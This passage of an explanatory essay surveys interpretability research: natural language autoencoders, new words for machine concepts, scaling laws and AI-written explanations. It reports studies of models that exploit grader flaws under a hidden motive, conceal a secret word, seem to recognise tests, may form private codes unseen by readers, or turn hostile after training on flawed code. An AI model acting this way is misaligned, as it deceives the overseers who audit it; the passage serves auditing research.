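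A more accurate description may still explain nothing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify it. A licence plate identifies a car without explaining how the engine works. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges the faithfulness of each claim separately, by whether the claim is true of the activation and grounded in it.

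Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the difference between identifying an activation and explaining it by comparing the reconstructor's output with the real activation. The verbalizer's own description produced a closer match than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when a single claim in the description was replaced with a false one, the original produced the closer match only 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The study is small and covers one released autoencoder. But it tested only claims about the conversation, which people can check for themselves. Claims about what the model intends may be even harder to get right.

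The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which, for example, the order of the passages could carry information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the passages, rewording them and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the passages' ordinary meaning. Denamganaï also found that rewording made little difference. The risk is still real, because in early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers' text became garbled while their scores kept rising.

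The strongest evidence for the descriptions comes from interventions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it. In another experiment, they edited descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added difference may simply act like a new instruction. The result would then show that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards.

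### What auditors have learned from the descriptions

The descriptions have been most useful for suggesting ideas that people can check in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English and left the answer in its original language. People can check this explanation by reading the faulty examples, without having to trust the verbalizer.

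It is harder to check whether a model privately recognises a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The signs also became rarer when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activations might track how artificial a prompt looks, without the model believing that it is being tested. The percentages are also rough. On one test, suspicions appeared more often in the model's own responses than in the descriptions, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 positions in each long response.

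In a stricter trial, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model whose motive they already knew. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the program that graded its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind this odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it could use the descriptions, and in less than 3 percent with other tools.

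This is a real improvement on a hard task, but the verbalizer had an unusual advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained what that model had learned. When it named the fictional study that had taught the model about the flaws, it may have relied more on its weights than on the activation. An auditor can use the clue either way, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence that the activation contained the motive.

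Descriptions of a model's activations can also reveal information that the model contains but cannot report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language or the period a book was written in. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a person with a stronger model wouldn't need the descriptions for this.

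The descriptions have done less well on what-if questions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Natural language autoencoders gave no improvement over reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing themselves tried to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and their results also stopped improving early in training. Some other results got worse while the reconstruction score continued to rise. For example, descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem less often. So developers who train only for a better score may get less informative descriptions.

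Comparing two models may be an easier use of verbalizers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. For each, they subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

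### New words for machine concepts

A verbalizer has to use existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that these words are not enough, because machines group things differently from people. A network may have a pattern that resembles the human idea of a positive review but differs from it in important ways. Researchers who label the pattern "sentiment" may stop looking for the differences. A new word would remind them that they have more to learn, and they could combine it with ordinary words in a sentence.

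One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary language can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues mostly accept this, but reply that people would struggle to talk about houses if they had to describe one each time, and could hardly invent a word like "houseboat". They also doubt that larger models will come to share human concepts. They expect the gap between machine and human concepts to widen as machines become better than people at more tasks, as it did in chess and Go.

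To teach a language model a new word, the researchers add it to the vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contain the word. The model's existing weights don't change, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. In one experiment, they trained a word that asks for a varied response, then had a Gemma model guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds a particular number within ten tries about 69 percent of the time. Without the new word, Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that its average chance of finding a particular number was only about 20 percent even after 100 tries. With the word in the prompt, it did far better.

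That word taught a human concept to a machine. To teach people one of the machine's concepts, they trained another word on responses that Gemma had rated highly. When they asked for responses that were extremely good in this new sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The good responses were effusive, and one of the bad ones refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. This suggests something about what Gemma rates highly, but people could have learned nearly as much by reading the responses it rated highest and lowest.

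In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The researchers then asked the model to define each word, and tested each definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. The definitions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, so the model could often describe a word that it had learned only from examples. Even the best single-word synonyms closed only 39 percent on average.

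The researchers had trained a word to prompt one-sentence answers, and one of the synonyms the model gave for it, "lack", was very strange. When they asked for "a lack answer", the average response shrank from about 43 sentences to 16. With a different Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models evidently connect "lack" with brevity in a way that people do not, which supports Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's claim that machines have concepts of their own.

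Models can also perform worse when people use new words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes an earlier finding that replacing one word in a sentence with a recently coined near-synonym almost halved machine translation quality.

These experiments show that people can use new words to control a model. They give much weaker evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts, because people already had words for flattery and brevity. A better test would name a concept that people have no word for, show them responses with and without the new word, and ask them to predict the word's effect on new prompts. If they could then teach the word to someone else, it would be part of a communicable theory. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts took something like the first half of this test, but nobody gave them names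 for what they were learning.

### What the training recipe predicts

Lillicrap and Kording would explain a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule, leaving the data as something nobody can summarise. For language models, this kind of explanation has been most successful at predicting average performance. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

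L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of pieces of training text, and L is the average natural logarithm of the model's perplexity. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion pieces of text, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text should reach 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, a better score for roughly the same amount of computing. DeepMind built this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it scored higher than Gopher on a wide range of tests. Other researchers later found errors in how DeepMind had fitted the constants, but developers still use formulas of this kind to plan their models.

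This formula is short and teachable, and it predicts the average error of models that nobody has built, but not what those models will be able to do. A perplexity of 6.9 instead of 7.3 could come from better grammar, more facts or better arithmetic. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's average error from much smaller models, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) notes that nobody had predicted that larger models would learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers discovered this, and the benefit of asking a model to think step by step, by trying prompts and observing the results.

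Knowing a model's training objective can sometimes help people predict a weakness. In *Embers of Autoregression*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where its likelihood shouldn't matter. They tested this on a simple cipher that shifts each letter through the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. The theory can be stated in one sentence, and anyone can use it to devise further tests.

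Knowing what the training data lacks can also help explain a model's errors. Keller and Eisenmann describe a puzzle in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what a person who finds it will believe is inside. Early models often gave the right answer, but many still answered "chocolate" when the bag was transparent. One research group suspected that models trained only on text had trouble working out what people can see. When the group stated that the person could see the contents, many of the errors disappeared.

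But the recipe doesn't fully determine how a network behaves, because training also involves random choices. McCoy and colleagues showed this in an earlier study of 100 copies of BERT, which were trained on the same examples and differed only in the random choices made during the last stage of training. On ordinary test questions, all the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On questions about whether a sentence like "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor" (it doesn't), scores ranged from 0 to 66 percent. An explanation that mentions only architecture, objective and data would be the same for every copy, so it can't account for these differences.

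The data can also have effects that people wouldn't guess from reading it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of the unrelated questions they tested, such as one about its wishes for humanity. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the examples explained that the user needed the code for a security class. The same year, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although readers could find no reference to owls in the numbers. This happened only when the two models started from the same or very similar weights.

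Training can therefore explain a particular behaviour, but usually only after someone has noticed it and has some idea of where to look. For Claude's Russian answers, the researchers needed descriptions of the activations to suspect the right part of the enormous training data.

### When AI systems write and check the explanations

People cannot read millions of descriptions, so they increasingly leave this work to AI systems. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and then use each description to predict when the neuron would be active. A program compared the predictions with the real activations. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. They add that a high score might partly reflect the predictor's skill at guessing,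 and that people don't understand the predictor either.

By 2026, AI systems did most of the steps in some investigations. In Anthropic's trial with the hidden motive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose which questions to ask and which activations to examine, a verbalizer described those activations, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions for Opus until its grades matched theirs. Bazzani and Mossing also used Claude models to judge most of their results.

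Mathematicians who rely on Lean also trust a machine's check, but Lean follows fixed rules, and people can inspect the program that applies them. No comparable program can check whether a model has an unstated suspicion that it is being tested. A language model that grades explanations makes errors, possibly the same ones as the system that wrote the explanations. In Anthropic's work, the verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the model being studied, and other Claude models write the first summaries and grade the results. If they all overlook the same thing, their agreement is very weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

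Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer might be more trustworthy than the model it describes, because its training rewards it for conveying what the activation contains. It might therefore do this honestly even if the original model would lie. That is possible, but Denamganaï's test suggests that the reward does little to penalise a single false claim.

People can still check some explanations without relying on another model's judgement. After researchers change rabbit to mouse, anyone can read how the rhyme ends. A program can score predictions about what a model will do under new conditions, whether a person or another model made the predictions. Researchers can also give a model a hidden motive and see whether an AI auditor finds it. A person who sees many such tests may learn when to rely on the auditor, as a patient can learn which doctor to trust without studying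 medicine. That person could then predict or control the model better with the auditor's help, but could explain the model's behaviour to others only if the auditor also gave an account short enough to use.

She would also have to trust that the tests resemble the cases she cares about. A motive that researchers have planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and nobody knows what success rate to expect for accidental ones. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator will treat the lack of any incriminating description as proof of innocence. At the success rates in Anthropic's trial, that lack would be very weak evidence. Suppose an auditor finds hidden motives 13 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If a regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and the auditor then reports nothing, the regulator should lower that estimate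 only to about 47 percent.
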